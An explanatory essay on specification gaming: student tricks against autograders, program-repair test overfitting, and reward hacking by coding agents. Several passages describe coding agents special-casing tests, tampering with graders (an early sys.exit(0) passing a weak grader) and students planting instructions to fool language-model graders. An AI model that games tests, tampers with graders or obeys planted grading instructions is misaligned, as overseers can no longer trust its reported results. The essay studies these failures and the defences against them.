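# Gaming the tests: what student autograder exploits and program repair overfitting teach about AI coding agents

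## What happens when tests stand in for the specification?

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one a person expects. A test suite is a finite set of these tests. A program's specification is everything it is supposed to do, on every input it might receive, and parts of it may exist only in the head of a customer or a teacher. Programmers can rarely check a program directly against its specification, so they use a test suite as a stand-in, since it often runs in seconds and gives a clear answer.

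In some settings, code is accepted or rejected solely on whether it passes tests. An autograder runs student code against tests and assigns marks. *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2023), a review of 121 papers, dates automatic grading of programming assignments to the 1960s. In automated program repair, software searches for or generates a change to a faulty program until the program's tests pass. The most recent example is the coding agent, a language model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps to complete a task.

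Students, repair tools and coding agents all sometimes produce code that passes the tests but misses the tests' purpose. This is a form of specification gaming, which means meeting a measured criterion without achieving what it was for. Researchers had studied it in classrooms and in repair tools for years before coding agents became common. Their findings help show whether agents' behaviour comes from the incentives or from the models themselves. Behaviour that all three groups show under similar conditions points to the incentives, while the models are the more likely cause if only learned models show it.

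### A leap-year function with three tests

Suppose a teacher asks for a function that takes a year and returns true if it is a leap year. The specification is the Gregorian calendar's rule that a leap year must be divisible by 4, and a century year must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not. The teacher writes three tests, which require true for 2000, false for 1999 and true for 2004. Here are four submissions in Python.

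```python
# A: the full rule
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

# B: an honest mistake
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

# C: hardcoding
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2004)

# D: grader tampering
import sys
sys.exit(0)
```

Submission B comes from a student who forgot or never knew the rule for century years. It passes because 2000 is a century year that follows the simple rule, but it is wrong for 1900.

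Submission C hardcodes its answers, meaning that it returns the expected outputs for known test inputs instead of computing them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) calls this special-casing when a coding agent does it. Its opening example is a prime-checking function with an extra line that returns false for 7, because an altered test accepts only that wrong answer.

Submission D contains no leap-year function. It ends the run before any test takes place and returns an exit code of 0, which signals that a program finished normally. If the autograder looks only at the exit code, it records a pass. This is grader tampering, which means changing, bypassing or feeding false results to the program that does the judging. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the published results of three repair tools in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate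 Patch Generation Systems* and found that some of the acceptance tests also checked only for an exit code of 0, whatever the output. Those tests accepted wrong programs because they were too weak, not because anyone had tampered with them.

To tell these submissions apart, the teacher can use held-out tests, which the code's author never sees and which are used only to check the result. Code that passes the tests used to produce it but fails held-out tests exhibits test overfitting, whether or not anyone intended it. The choice of held-out tests affects which errors they catch. Between 1900 and 2100, submission B is wrong for two years and submission C for 47. Testing ten years drawn at random from that range would expose C more than nine times in ten, but B only about one time in ten. A single held-out test for 1900 would expose B but not C, because 1900 is not on C's list and C therefore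 returns false, which is correct. Submission D passes every held-out test that the same weak grader runs.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, turn the idea into a measurement for coding agents. Each of their 30 tasks has a written specification, visible tests that check features one at a time, and held-out tests that combine the same features. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out query does both at once. If s_val is the share of visible tests that a program passes and s_test the share of held-out tests, the gap is

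Δ = s_val − s_test.

An agent that passes every visible test and 60 per cent of the held-out ones has a gap of 40 percentage points. The held-out tests check only what the written specification requires, and for each task a reference program passes both suites. The gap can therefore result from an honest mistake, but not from an impossible or unstated requirement.

### Why a pass is weaker evidence from some authors than from others

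Repair researchers have standard terms for this distinction. Qi and colleagues call a patch (a change to a program's code) plausible if the changed program gives the right output for every input in the test suite. A correct patch also meets the specification, including the parts that no test checks. The same terms apply to whole programs. All four leap-year submissions get past the weak grader, but only A, B and C are plausible, and only A is correct.

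As long as the tests agree with the specification, every correct program passes them. The correct programs are therefore a subset of the passing programs, and the probability that a passing program is correct is

P(correct | passes) = P(correct) / P(passes),

where both probabilities on the right refer to the programs that a particular author is likely to submit. The test suite settles which programs pass. It does not settle how often a given author will produce each of them. Suppose that of 100 students 70 write the full rule, 25 write submission B and five fail the tests. A pass then means a correct program in 70 cases out of 95, or about 74 per cent. Now suppose that a search program tries simple expressions until one passes. It may well stop at "the year is even", which gives the right answer for 2000, 1999 and 2004 and the wrong one for 2002. If it always stops there, a pass from this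 author means a correct program in no cases at all, on the same three tests.

Real repair tools show the same dependence. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Long and Rinard (2016) counted the patches that two tools, SPR and Prophet, could generate for 69 defects in eight open-source projects. In all but one project, the parts of the search spaces that the tools explored typically contained hundreds of times more plausible patches (those that pass the tests) than correct ones, and up to a thousand times more. A tool that picked at random among the passing patches would therefore be right less than once in a hundred attempts. SPR instead tries candidates in an order set by handwritten rules, and its first passing patch was correct for 11 of the 19 defects that had a correct patch in the basic search space. Prophet orders candidates by features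 learned from successful human patches, and its first passing patch was correct for 15 of the same 19. With only 19 defects, the difference of four between the tools should not carry much weight by itself, but chance is a much less likely explanation for how far both tools outperform random selection.

Better tests also help because fewer wrong programs pass them. PHP, the exception among the eight projects, had at least ten times as many test cases as any other, and Long and Rinard found only tens of plausible patches there for each correct one. However, no ordering or test suite can help if the author cannot produce a correct program. For 45 of the 69 defects, none of the search spaces Long and Rinard examined contained a correct patch.

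The subset relation no longer holds when a test is wrong. Zhong and colleagues deliberately alter tests to contradict the written task, so no program can both pass and meet the specification. They then count every pass as a shortcut.

### What each author knows, sees and gains

Which passing program an author chooses depends partly on knowledge and ability, and partly on the incentive structure. The incentive structure includes what earns a reward, what feedback the author receives, what the author can see or change, and what happens if the author fails or is caught. In the leap-year assignment, students might earn one mark per passed test, get a message naming each failed test, have a readable copy of the three tests, and face a lower mark for failing or a misconduct hearing for cheating. Changing one of these conditions changes which shortcuts are available. A student who cannot read the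 tests has no list of years to hardcode, and Messer and colleagues report that many teachers hide some or all of the tests for this reason.

The table compares the usual arrangements. The entries for repair tools follow *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018). Those for coding agents mainly follow the set-up of Zhong and colleagues, who chose it to resemble ordinary software work.

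| | Student | Repair tool | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the specification | Written assignment, lectures, questions to the teacher | Only the tests and the faulty program | Written task and any existing code |
| Sight of the tests | All, some or none | All, including at least one that fails | Often all |
| Power to change things | Own submission | Selected statements in the faulty program | Any file open to it, sometimes the tests too |
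| Gain from a pass | Marks | None; the tool outputs the patch | The task counts as finished; in training, possibly reward |

The repair tool differs from the others because it has no motive, and its input contains nothing about a calendar or any other purpose the program serves. Yu and colleagues point out that a test suite is essentially a list of inputs and outputs, and so an incomplete specification, yet it is the only one the tool has. A human programmer fills the gaps from general knowledge. Qi and colleagues conclude that a test suite can be adequate for human developers but inadequate for a tool that works with less context.

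Students and agents have a written specification, which may include requirements that tests of a program's output cannot check. For example, an assignment might require students to compute Fibonacci numbers with a recursive function, one that calls itself. A loop would produce the same numbers and pass the same tests. Messer and colleagues treat using the required method as a separate kind of correctness from producing the right output.

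A failed attempt has little consequence for a repair tool, which moves on to the next candidate. The same can be true for an agent. Zhong and colleagues, for example, allowed up to ten submissions per run, with feedback about the failed tests after each. For students, the consequences depend on the course, since some courses allow unlimited resubmission and others penalise it.

Coding agents differ from students and program repair tools in that tests may also have shaped the model before it received the task. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more frequent. For coding tasks, the scoring rule can be a test suite, in which case training makes any method that scores well more frequent, including shortcuts.

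Reward hacking is specification gaming in which an AI model exploits a measured criterion that is, or resembles, its training reward. Zhao and colleagues apply the term to any positive gap between results on visible and held-out tests. A gap alone doesn't justify that term, because submission B would produce one too. "Test overfitting" is a safer name for what the gap measures.

### Paying for the part of a job that can be measured

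Economists have studied the same problem in wages. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills that standardised exams cover. In one version of the paper's model, a worker divides attention between an unmeasured activity, t₁, and a measured one, t₂, and earns a fixed sum plus a rate α for measured performance. An hour of either activity is equally demanding, so the worker gives all their attention to t₂ whenever α is positive. If the job is worthless without some t₁, the employer does best to set α to zero and pay a fixed wage. The proof also assumes that people will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it as the employer asks. That is plausible for a teacher or an interested student,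 but not for a repair tool, which would have no basis for choosing between patches without the tests.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI. Its agent has limited effort to divide among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Let wᵢ be the true value of dimension i, rᵢ the weight that the evaluation gives it, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if a covered dimension were worth λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an uncovered one only (1 − λ)wᵢ. Uncovered dimensions lose the most relative to their true value, so they receive less effort than they should. This result is a theorem, but the size of the shortfall in a real agent depends on λ, and estimating λ would require comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.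 Limited effort explains only some wrong programs. The century rule takes one extra condition in a line of code, so a student who leaves it out has probably forgotten it.

Two laws from the 1970s express related ideas without a formal model. Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when it gave up direct limits on bank lending, partly because his research had found a stable relation between the amount of money people hold, their incomes and interest rates. Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that the relation broke down within a couple of years. Similar relations failed in most developed countries, and the worst failure was nearly always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. Goodhart turned this into a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference: a statistical regularity collapses once a government relies on it for control. In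 the popular version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about how governments evaluate social programmes, proposed what is now called Campbell's law: the more people use a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a school experiment in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to particular questions on the final test, much as a programmer might hardcode the expected outputs of a test suite.

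Wang and Huang divide gaming into a Goodhart stage, in which an agent exploits gaps in the evaluation, and a Campbell stage, in which it degrades the evaluation system itself. They conjecture, with only a partial formal analysis, that agents move from the first stage to the second above some capability threshold. The threshold must depend on the grader as well as the agent, since submission D needs only two lines of code.

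## How do students trick automatic graders?

*Smart Like a Fox* (Kratzke, 2019) examined the work of 192 students in two first-semester Java courses at Lübeck University of Applied Sciences in the winter of 2018/19. Of these students, 113 were in computer science and 79 were in a programme that mixed information technology with design. Kratzke found no similar study in a literature review, but thought that many programming teachers already partly knew students' tricks from experience.

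The two courses had 29 and 20 exercises. The Virtual Programming Lab (VPL), an autograder for the teaching platform Moodle, marked all of them. Students who solved more than half could take a special test for a 10 per cent bonus on the written exam, so any single exercise was worth very little. Advisers and student tutors held a weekly 90-minute session for anyone who got stuck.

The study began by accident, when Kratzke noticed a line in one student's draft that had nothing to do with the exercise. It printed system properties of the machine running the code, such as the Java version, the installation directory and the user account. The information was harmless, and the line was gone by the final submission, but the student had evidently been looking around inside the grader. VPL kept every version of every submission, so Kratzke could go back and read the drafts. Students didn't know about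 this log, and neither they nor the teaching staff knew about the analysis. When Kratzke found a trick, the student heard nothing about it and faced no penalty.

There were 3,344 submissions, too many to read, so each week a script picked six samples for Kratzke to search by hand. Three were top-ten lists: the submissions with the most requests for a grade, those with the most saved versions, and those that reached full marks after scoring poorly in earlier attempts. The fourth contained submissions with unusually many terms such as `if` and `return`. The fifth contained submissions with terms that could stop a program or had a special meaning for VPL. The sixth contained ten submissions chosen at random.

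### Four ways around one exercise

Kratzke explains the tricks with an exercise called countChar. Students write a method (Java's term for a function) that counts how often a character occurs in a text, ignoring capitalization. The assignment gives four examples. The answer is 1 for "a" in "Abc" and for "A" in "abc", 0 for "x" in "ABC", and 3 for "!" in "!!!". A genuine solution converts everything to lower case, checks each character in the text and adds 1 for each match. Here are simplified versions of three tricks.

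```java
// Hardcoding: right for the four examples
int countChar(char c, String text) {
    if (text.equals("!!!")) return 3;
    if (text.equals("ABC")) return 0;
    return 1;
}

// Evasion: looks recursive, but a loop does the counting
int countChar(char c, String text) {
    return countChar(c, text, 0);
}
int countChar(char c, String text, int n) {
    for (char x : text.toLowerCase().toCharArray())
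        if (x == Character.toLowerCase(c)) n++;
    return n;
}

// Redirection: the teacher's own solution does the work
int countChar(char c, String text) {
    return Solution.countChar(c, text);
}
```

Kratzke found 105 cases, and 66 of them were hardcoding, which the paper calls overfitting. VPL's feedback showed students the test calls and the expected results, so they only had to copy them. One example in the paper has a separate condition for each known call and returns 42 for everything else. Another combines several calls in one long condition, so limiting the number of `return` statements would do little to stop hardcoding.

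Evasion, with 31 cases, means avoiding the programming technique that the exercise is meant to teach. For example, a teacher might ask for a recursive countChar, a method that calls itself on shorter and shorter text. Java allows two methods to share a name if they take different arguments, so in the evasive version, countChar appears to call itself but actually calls a second countChar that contains an ordinary loop. When an exercise asked for functional programming, a style that avoids loops, students wrapped a loop in a lambda (a short function without a name), which made the code look functional.

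As with the Fibonacci exercise, tests of the output cannot catch evasion. The student's intention is also harder to judge. A student who returns 42 instead of counting letters knows that the function doesn't count them, but a beginner who puts a loop inside a lambda may think the teacher wanted that.

Redirection was rarer, with six cases, and it depended on VPL leaking some of its grading code. VPL compiles the student's code together with the grading code, runs the result and reads the output. If a student misspells the method's name as `countChars`, the grading code cannot find `countChar`, compilation fails, and VPL shows the student the compiler's error message. The message includes the line of grading code that failed, which compares `Submission.countChar('a', "Abc")` with `Solution.countChar('a', "Abc")`.

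The student now knows that a reference solution exists, what it is called, and that it sits in the same program as the submission. The student can then correct the spelling and have the submission call `Solution.countChar`. This makes the grader compare the reference solution with itself, so the outputs match on every input, including any that the teacher has held out. A student who understands this can also submit broken code on purpose to see what the error messages reveal.

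Injection accounted for the last two cases. VPL's grading code prints its results as text, and VPL reads the grade from a line in a particular format. The student's code can print to the same text. In Kratzke's example, countChar prints a line that awards 100 points and then ends the run before the real checks can report anything. Like the leap-year submission that quits early, this is grader tampering. The student has to know the format, but can find it documented with a quick web search.

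### How common were the tricks?

Of the 105 cases detected, Kratzke classes 63 per cent as hardcoding, 30 per cent as evasion, 6 per cent as redirection and 1 per cent as injection, although the two injection cases are nearer 2 per cent of the total. These figures don't show how often students cheat, and Kratzke warns several times against using them that way.

Kratzke found tricks in 105 of the submissions inspected. That is nearly a fifth, whether the total was 570, as the paper states, or 606, the sum of its weekly figures. But most of those submissions were in the sample because something about them looked suspicious, so this share doesn't show how common tricks were overall. Dividing the 105 cases by all 3,344 submissions gives about 3 per cent, which would be right only if the more than 2,700 unread submissions contained no tricks.

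The split between the four patterns is no more reliable. The sample of programs with unusually many conditions contained a lot of hardcoding because hardcoded answers consist largely of conditions. Kratzke also added checks to the grader after discovering new tricks, so a trick that had worked once might not work again. Hardcoding fell from 30 cases in the first three weeks of sampling to three in the last two weeks. Students had become better programmers by then, but they were also submitting less and facing a stricter grader.

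According to Kratzke, about 15 per cent of students took advantage of automatic grading. This is the paper's best-known figure, and in these courses it would mean about 29 people, with three to four detected cases each. The paper doesn't explain how Kratzke derived the number of students from the number of cases, and the figure depends on the same selective samples. It is a rough impression of two courses at one university and a poor basis for generalising about students.

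In response, Kratzke built JEdUnit, a Java testing framework for teaching that randomises tests, inspects students' code and isolates it from the grader. In a later programming course, the framework detected all four patterns, and cheating fell to zero. This is encouraging, but JEdUnit was designed to detect tricks Kratzke already knew, so the count might have missed other kinds.

### The same tricks in later courses

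Some students try to hardcode answers even when the grader makes this nearly pointless. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (Challen and Nordick, 2025) describes Questioner, an autograder built for a large introductory course at the University of Illinois. It generates many random test inputs and compares each submission's behaviour with that of a reference solution. Thousands of students have used it on almost 800 exercises. Staff still saw students try to list all the test cases in one long if-else statement, which Challen and Nordick attribute to frustration. Questioner now rejects any submission that has far more branches than the reference solution. The limit is also well below the number of tests, so a submission cannot have a separate branch for every test.

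Questioner also guards against evasion. If the reference solution is recursive, the submission must be too, and an exercise on sorting can block Java's built-in sorting methods. Challen and Nordick don't count attempts of either kind, so their experience confirms that the behaviour exists at a much larger scale but doesn't show how common it is.

Evasion may be a bigger problem in advanced courses, which often teach how a program should reach its result. *Beyond Simple Input-Output Assessment Tasks* (Jordao, 2026) reports on an operating systems course at the University of São Paulo that also uses VPL. One exercise teaches the mutex, a lock that lets only one thread (a part of a program that runs alongside others) change shared data at a time. If four threads each add 1 to a shared counter 1,000 times without a lock, some additions can overwrite each other and the total may come out too low.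 With a lock, the total is always 4,000. But a student can get the same total without creating any threads, by multiplying 4 by 1,000. Multiplying the inputs also produces the expected output in Jordao's exercise. Exercises on pointers, which hold memory addresses, have a similar weakness, because students can use the processor's registers instead.

Jordao's response was to add another grader, called SAGE, which uses a language model to read the exercise and the student's code and score from 0 to 10 how well the code does what the exercise asked. The instructor can then check suspicious submissions by hand. In Jordao's experience, the larger models seemed accurate, though they could still miss violations. Jordao describes tricks that students can easily use but doesn't say how many students used them.

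Quantum computing courses have the same problem, since quite different programs can produce identical measurement statistics. *ITAS* (2026) presents a quantum computing tutoring system that uses a language model to check both the output and the approach. It fails submissions that get the right output without using the concept being taught.

### Students who write to the grader

A language model can check things that output tests cannot, but it also reads whatever else the student has written. In prompt injection, a student includes an instruction to the grader in the submission, and the model may follow it as though it came from the teacher.

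The best-documented case is a spring 2024 course on generative AI at National Taiwan University, described in *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 graded six of the ten assignments for 1,028 students by directly reading the essays and other text they submitted. Of the 838 students who agreed to share their survey answers, 47 per cent said they had tried to manipulate the grader on at least one assignment, and 44 per cent said they had done so on one particular essay assignment. When the teachers later had GPT-4 review the submissions for that essay, it also flagged about 44 per cent, though not necessarily the right students.

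In one of the successful attempts, a submission scored 94 points on a 10-point scale in all 20 repeated runs. The teachers tried to strengthen their instructions to the grader, but students reported that it was still easy to fool on the last assignment.

Manipulation was easy in this course. Students could read the grader's instructions, run it about 80 times for free during a two-week assignment, and hand in whichever result they liked best. Chiang and colleagues had not banned manipulation, because they considered the weaknesses of language-model graders a worthwhile topic for the course. A few students also complained that the grader sometimes did not seem to give the highest score unless they tricked it.

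Knowledge and interest probably mattered too. 51 per cent of electrical engineering and computer science students tried it, compared with 27 per cent of liberal arts students. Chiang and colleagues caution that this may be much less common in other courses.

In a data science course in December 2024, far fewer students seem to have tried to trick the grader, even though the project openly invited them to. It asked them to write a data analysis program and convince a language model that the program and its output were good. The instructor, who warns in *Hacking LLMs* (2024) that students will try to hack such graders, wanted to see how they would do it. According to *When and how to copy assignments*, a page by the same instructor, fewer than 20 students made an explicit attempt, out of about 650 submissions. The comparison with Taiwan is loose because this figure counts attempts the instructor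 noticed in one project, while the Taiwan figure counts what students admitted to over six assignments.

One student in the data science course went much further. When the instructor ran the student's program to grade it, it gave the student access to the instructor's computer and changed the stored marks. The instructor had invited persuasion but had not expected an attack on the grading system. Rerunning every evaluation took more than a day.

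Whether persuasion counts as gaming depends on the assignment. OpenAI's *the assignment was to hack the grader* describes one called Hack Your Grade, in which students try to talk a chatbot into a better grade and receive whatever grade it finally assigns. A student who succeeds has met the assignment's specification.

Under conditions closer to a normal exam, no attempts were detected. In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) had a language model examine 247 operating systems students at Bar-Ilan University about programs they had submitted. The system flagged no planted instructions in 546 examinations. Students had 16 minutes to type their answers in a recorded room, for a mark that counted, so they had little chance to experiment and more reason to worry about being caught. The result is still weaker than it looks, because the system may have missed attempts and checked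 only the answers typed in the exam rather than the code that students had written beforehand.

The likely gain from planting instructions for an AI grader has also shrunk since 2024. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, planted instructions in student essays and research papers and ran about 40,000 grading trials. Scores from three leading models of the time rose by an average of only 2.6 percentage points, although one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, was off by more than 10 points in some conditions. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, inflated its scores by nearly 20 points. The leading models mentioned the planted text in only 1.4 per cent of trials, so a teacher who relies on the model to report attempts will usually miss them, and a student whose attempt fails may face no penalty.

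Graders of programming work show a similar difference between models. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) built a grader for notebooks, which are documents that combine code, text and charts, and used it in a machine learning course with 24 students. They then wrote 18 manipulative notebooks by adding six kinds of planted text to each of three weak answers. None of the 18 raised the average score from GPT-4.1. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, all six kinds raised the score on one of the three questions, by an average of one point out of ten. Researchers wrote the planted text in both experiments, so the results show how easily the graders can be manipulated but not how often students try.

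### What each trick requires

The tricks demand very different kinds of knowledge, and held-out tests reliably threaten only one of them.

| Trick | What the student has to know | Result on held-out tests of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoding | The test inputs and expected results | Usually fails |
| Evading the required method | That nobody checks the method | Passes |
| Redirecting to the reference solution | The name of the solution, and that student code can call it | Passes, as long as the solution stays within reach |
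| Injecting a grade | The format in which the grader reads marks | Makes no difference if the false grade is accepted |
| Planting instructions | That a language model reads the submission | Depends on the rest of the code |

Of the 105 cases in Lübeck, 97 were hardcoding or evasion, which required no knowledge of how the grader worked. The samples were too selective to be strong evidence, but this fits Kratzke's view that novices use these two methods as a last resort. Redirection and injection require some understanding of how the grader is built, or at least a revealing error message. Students can plant instructions for the same purpose as injecting a grade, but they can write them in ordinary language, which may be why more than a quarter of the liberal arts students in Taiwan tried it.

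Hidden tests don't stop students from submitting a loop in place of recursion, and a student may still work out the test inputs through repeated submissions and hardcode the answers.

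## How do submission rules and feedback change what students do?

A student needs many attempts to work out an autograder's test inputs by trial and error. Many courses let students submit at any time, count only the best mark, and don't penalize failed attempts. Under these rules, it makes sense for students to rely on the autograder to check their code, because its tests decide the mark, while writing their own tests takes time and usually earns no credit.

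The University of California, Berkeley, made this even easier by giving students a program that runs the grader's tests on their own computers. According to *A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale* (2020), students now often rerun the autograder after every change to their code. This reduces frustration and helps them past points where they would get stuck, but it may make them more dependent on the feedback. Several introductory courses have therefore tried "velocity limiting", which caps the number of attempts in a given period. Without such limits, the number can get very high, with a maximum of 211 submissions for one task in the logs behind *Predicting student performance using data from an auto-grading system* (2021).

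Unlike hardcoding or injecting a grade, repeated submission may well end in a correct program. But it can undermine learning to check one's own code, a purpose of the assignment that the grader's tests don't measure. Some courses have changed their submission rules between semesters while keeping the assignments much the same. Comparing those semesters gives some idea of how similar but not identical groups of students respond to different incentives.

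### A penalty for making the program worse

A regression is a software change that breaks something that used to work. Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021), in *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY*, tried a regression penalty in a third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia. Whenever a team's score dropped from one submission to the next, the team permanently lost half the difference. For example, a drop from 89 to 87 per cent took one point off the final grade. The teachers told students to think of each submission as a release to a client, who would not want a new version to remove working features.

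The comparison covers the first stage of the course project, a program of about 1,000 lines that the grader checked with 42 tests. Students worked in pairs, 163 without the penalty in autumn 2019 and 137 with it in early 2020.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions per team | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Submissions that lowered the score | 8.5% | 2% |
| Teams whose score dropped at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
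| Median mark | 97% | 96% |
| Mean mark | 92% | 82% |

A simple calculation shows why the penalty should discourage submissions. Let p be the probability that a new submission lowers the score, d the size of the drop, and g the gain if the score rises instead. The best score counted in both semesters, so without a penalty the expected change in the mark is (1 − p)g, which is never negative. With the penalty it is

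(1 − p)g − pd/2.

Suppose a team fears a drop of 20 points. If its score is 70 and it hopes to gain 30, submitting is worthwhile as long as p is below 3/4. If its score is 95 and it can gain only 5, p has to be below 1/3. Twelve groups reported that they stopped at 90 to 95 per cent because a perfect score wasn't worth the risk. The course forgave each team's worst regression, and none of the 12 had used this allowance, so they had nothing to lose by trying once more. They were responding to a penalty they believed was harsher than the actual rule.

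Students' comments suggest that the penalty changed how they worked. Baniassad and colleagues asked an open question about whether and how it had changed their work, without mentioning testing, and 241 of 247 students answered. Of these, 163 described being more careful before submitting, 83 said they did more of their own testing, and 50 mentioned stress.

The size of the effect is much less certain, because the course changed in other ways too. In autumn, students could see their grade only once every 12 hours, and part of the mark depended on how much of their code their own tests exercised. The teachers removed both rules when they introduced the penalty. They also supplied basic checks that students could run without risk, although only 14 students mentioned using them. Removing the 12-hour wait should have encouraged more submissions, which makes the decline more impressive. But the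 autumn count may be too high, because it includes every upload that affected the program's main functions, and partners also uploaded code just to share it. Baniassad and colleagues consider the count fair because students knew that the grader scored every upload, and each upload returned some useful feedback.

The ten-point fall in the mean mark is harder to explain than the fall in submissions. The average penalty was only 1.45 points. Twelve teams that each gave up at most ten points would lower the mean by less than one point, and the one team that reported failing because it missed the deadline would lower it by less than one more. Together with the penalty, these account for about three of the ten points. Baniassad and colleagues conjecture that the earlier marks were inflated because students could submit without risk, and that the later marks reflect their understanding better. Alternatively,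 weaker teams may have needed the feedback and produced worse programs without it. The study reports no separate exam or held-out tests that could distinguish these explanations. The median hardly changed, so the fall was mainly at the lower end of the class.

### Making students wait or making them pay

A course can also limit attempts directly. Butler and Herman (2023), in *First Try, No (Autograder) Warm Up*, compared two such limits in a University of Illinois computer architecture course that 300 to 400 students take each semester. In spring 2022, students had one full-credit submission every 12 hours until the deadline. In autumn 2022, they had two full-credit submissions in total, and each later submission was worth less until no credit remained.

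The two rules encourage different habits. Under the time limit, unused attempts are lost, so a student who starts four days before the deadline gets about eight chances and one who starts the day before gets about two. This encourages students to start early, but also to submit code they haven't finished checking. Under the points limit, students don't lose attempts by waiting, and a careless attempt uses up part of a limited supply. To discourage procrastination, the autumn course added a small bonus for a correct solution 24 hours before the deadline.

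Butler and Herman measured how often a group's first submission was correct, using the eight labs (long programming assignments) that had stayed the same. Each lab had two parts, the first worth 20 per cent of the marks and the second worth 80 per cent. In the second part, the share of correct first submissions rose in all eight labs, and six of the increases were statistically significant. In one lab it went from 52.6 to 76.1 per cent. In the first part, the increase was statistically significant in just one lab, and the share fell slightly in two. Students may have taken more care when a part was worth more marks. However, in three labs, more than 85 per cent of first submissions for the first part were already correct under the old rule, which left little room for improvement.

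The increase in correct first attempts is consistent with students checking their work before submitting, but it doesn't show how they checked it, and Butler and Herman did not measure testing directly. The early bonus and the change of students could also have contributed. Still, some students' explanations closely match the incentives. At the start of the autumn semester, 166 of 248 students said they would prefer the time limit. Many of them said they would start early to get as many full-credit attempts as possible, and they often planned to use the grader's feedback as part of their testing, which the teachers wanted to discourage.

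In a third comparison, average marks did not fall when extra submissions were penalised. *A Comparison of Immediate and Scheduled Feedback in Introductory Programming Projects* (Leinonen, Denny and Whalley, 2022) studied a first-year engineering course with more than 900 students a year. In 2019, students who submitted before either of two optional early deadlines received feedback once that deadline had passed. In 2020, students got immediate feedback during the last five days, but after two free submissions for each task, each further one carried a 10 per cent penalty, up to a maximum of 70 per cent. The average project mark was 86.8 per cent in 2019 and 88.7 per cent in 2020.

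Students still spread their submissions more evenly over the day in 2020, whereas in 2019 submissions bunched up just before each deadline. The share of surveyed students who agreed they had received helpful feedback fell from 87.5 to 71.7 per cent, even though the 2020 rules offered more free feedback in total. The penalty may have annoyed students, but the fall could also be due to differences between the projects or to the COVID-19 pandemic, which moved about half of the 2020 semester online.

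The 2019 course also shows that comparing students who chose to behave differently can be misleading. Among students who had failed the first half of the course, those who submitted for the first early deadline averaged 72.7 per cent on the project, while those who submitted only at the end averaged 40.2 per cent. Early feedback may have helped, but students who are ready to submit eight days early are probably also better organised or further along.

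Submission rules can have effects that teachers don't intend. Leinonen and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that gave students an "energy bar" that drained with each submission and refilled over time. Its designers wanted students to start earlier, but students submitted less instead. Before Baniassad and colleagues switched to counting each student's best submission, they counted the last one, so students restored their best version and resubmitted it just before the deadline.

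### Pupils who game tutoring software

Researchers have studied a similar problem by watching pupils use maths tutoring software. The software tells pupils at once whether an answer is right and offers hints that become more specific until the last one gives the answer. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) uses the term "gaming the system" for getting correct answers and moving on by exploiting regularities in the software's feedback and help. A pupil might click through the hints until the answer appears, or enter 1, 2, 3 and so on until the software accepts a number. Baker and colleagues distinguish this from cheating because it uses loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them.

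Students were gaming learning software long before the behaviour had that name. *Gaming the System*, Baker's retrospective on the field, traces the first report to 1973, when pupils worked on teletype machines. *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of students game at least some of the time, depending on the software.

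In the 2004 study, 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 used tutoring software on scatterplots for two class periods and took tests before and after. Two observers watched one pupil at a time, in a fixed order, for 20 seconds each, looking from the corner of the eye so that the pupil wouldn't notice. For each of the 563 observations, they recorded whether the pupil was working, talking about the work, chatting about something else, doing something else alone, inactive or gaming the software.

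Gaming took up 3 per cent of the time, and the observers saw 24 per cent of pupils do it at least once. Yet it was the only unproductive behaviour with a statistically significant link to lower scores on the second test. The correlation was −0.38, or −0.34 after adjusting for earlier test results. Chatting took up 11 per cent of the time, but its correlation of −0.19 could easily have been due to chance.

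Pupils who know little might both game more and score lower, so Baker and colleagues also compared pupils with similar starting points. The eight who gamed most averaged 8 per cent on the first test and 44 per cent on the second. Another 24 pupils, whom the observers never saw gaming, rose from 7 per cent to 68 per cent. If the groups did not differ, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The observers watched each pupil for less than three minutes on average, so one or two sightings could determine a pupil's group.

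Even a firm correlation wouldn't show that gaming caused the poor results. Baker and colleagues offer two explanations. Some pupils may care more about finishing than about understanding, which would harm their learning even when they aren't gaming. Others may expect to fail, and so game the steps they find hardest, which are the ones they most need to practise. Boredom seems less likely, because the eight frequent gamers spent about as much time on other distractions as pupils who never gamed.

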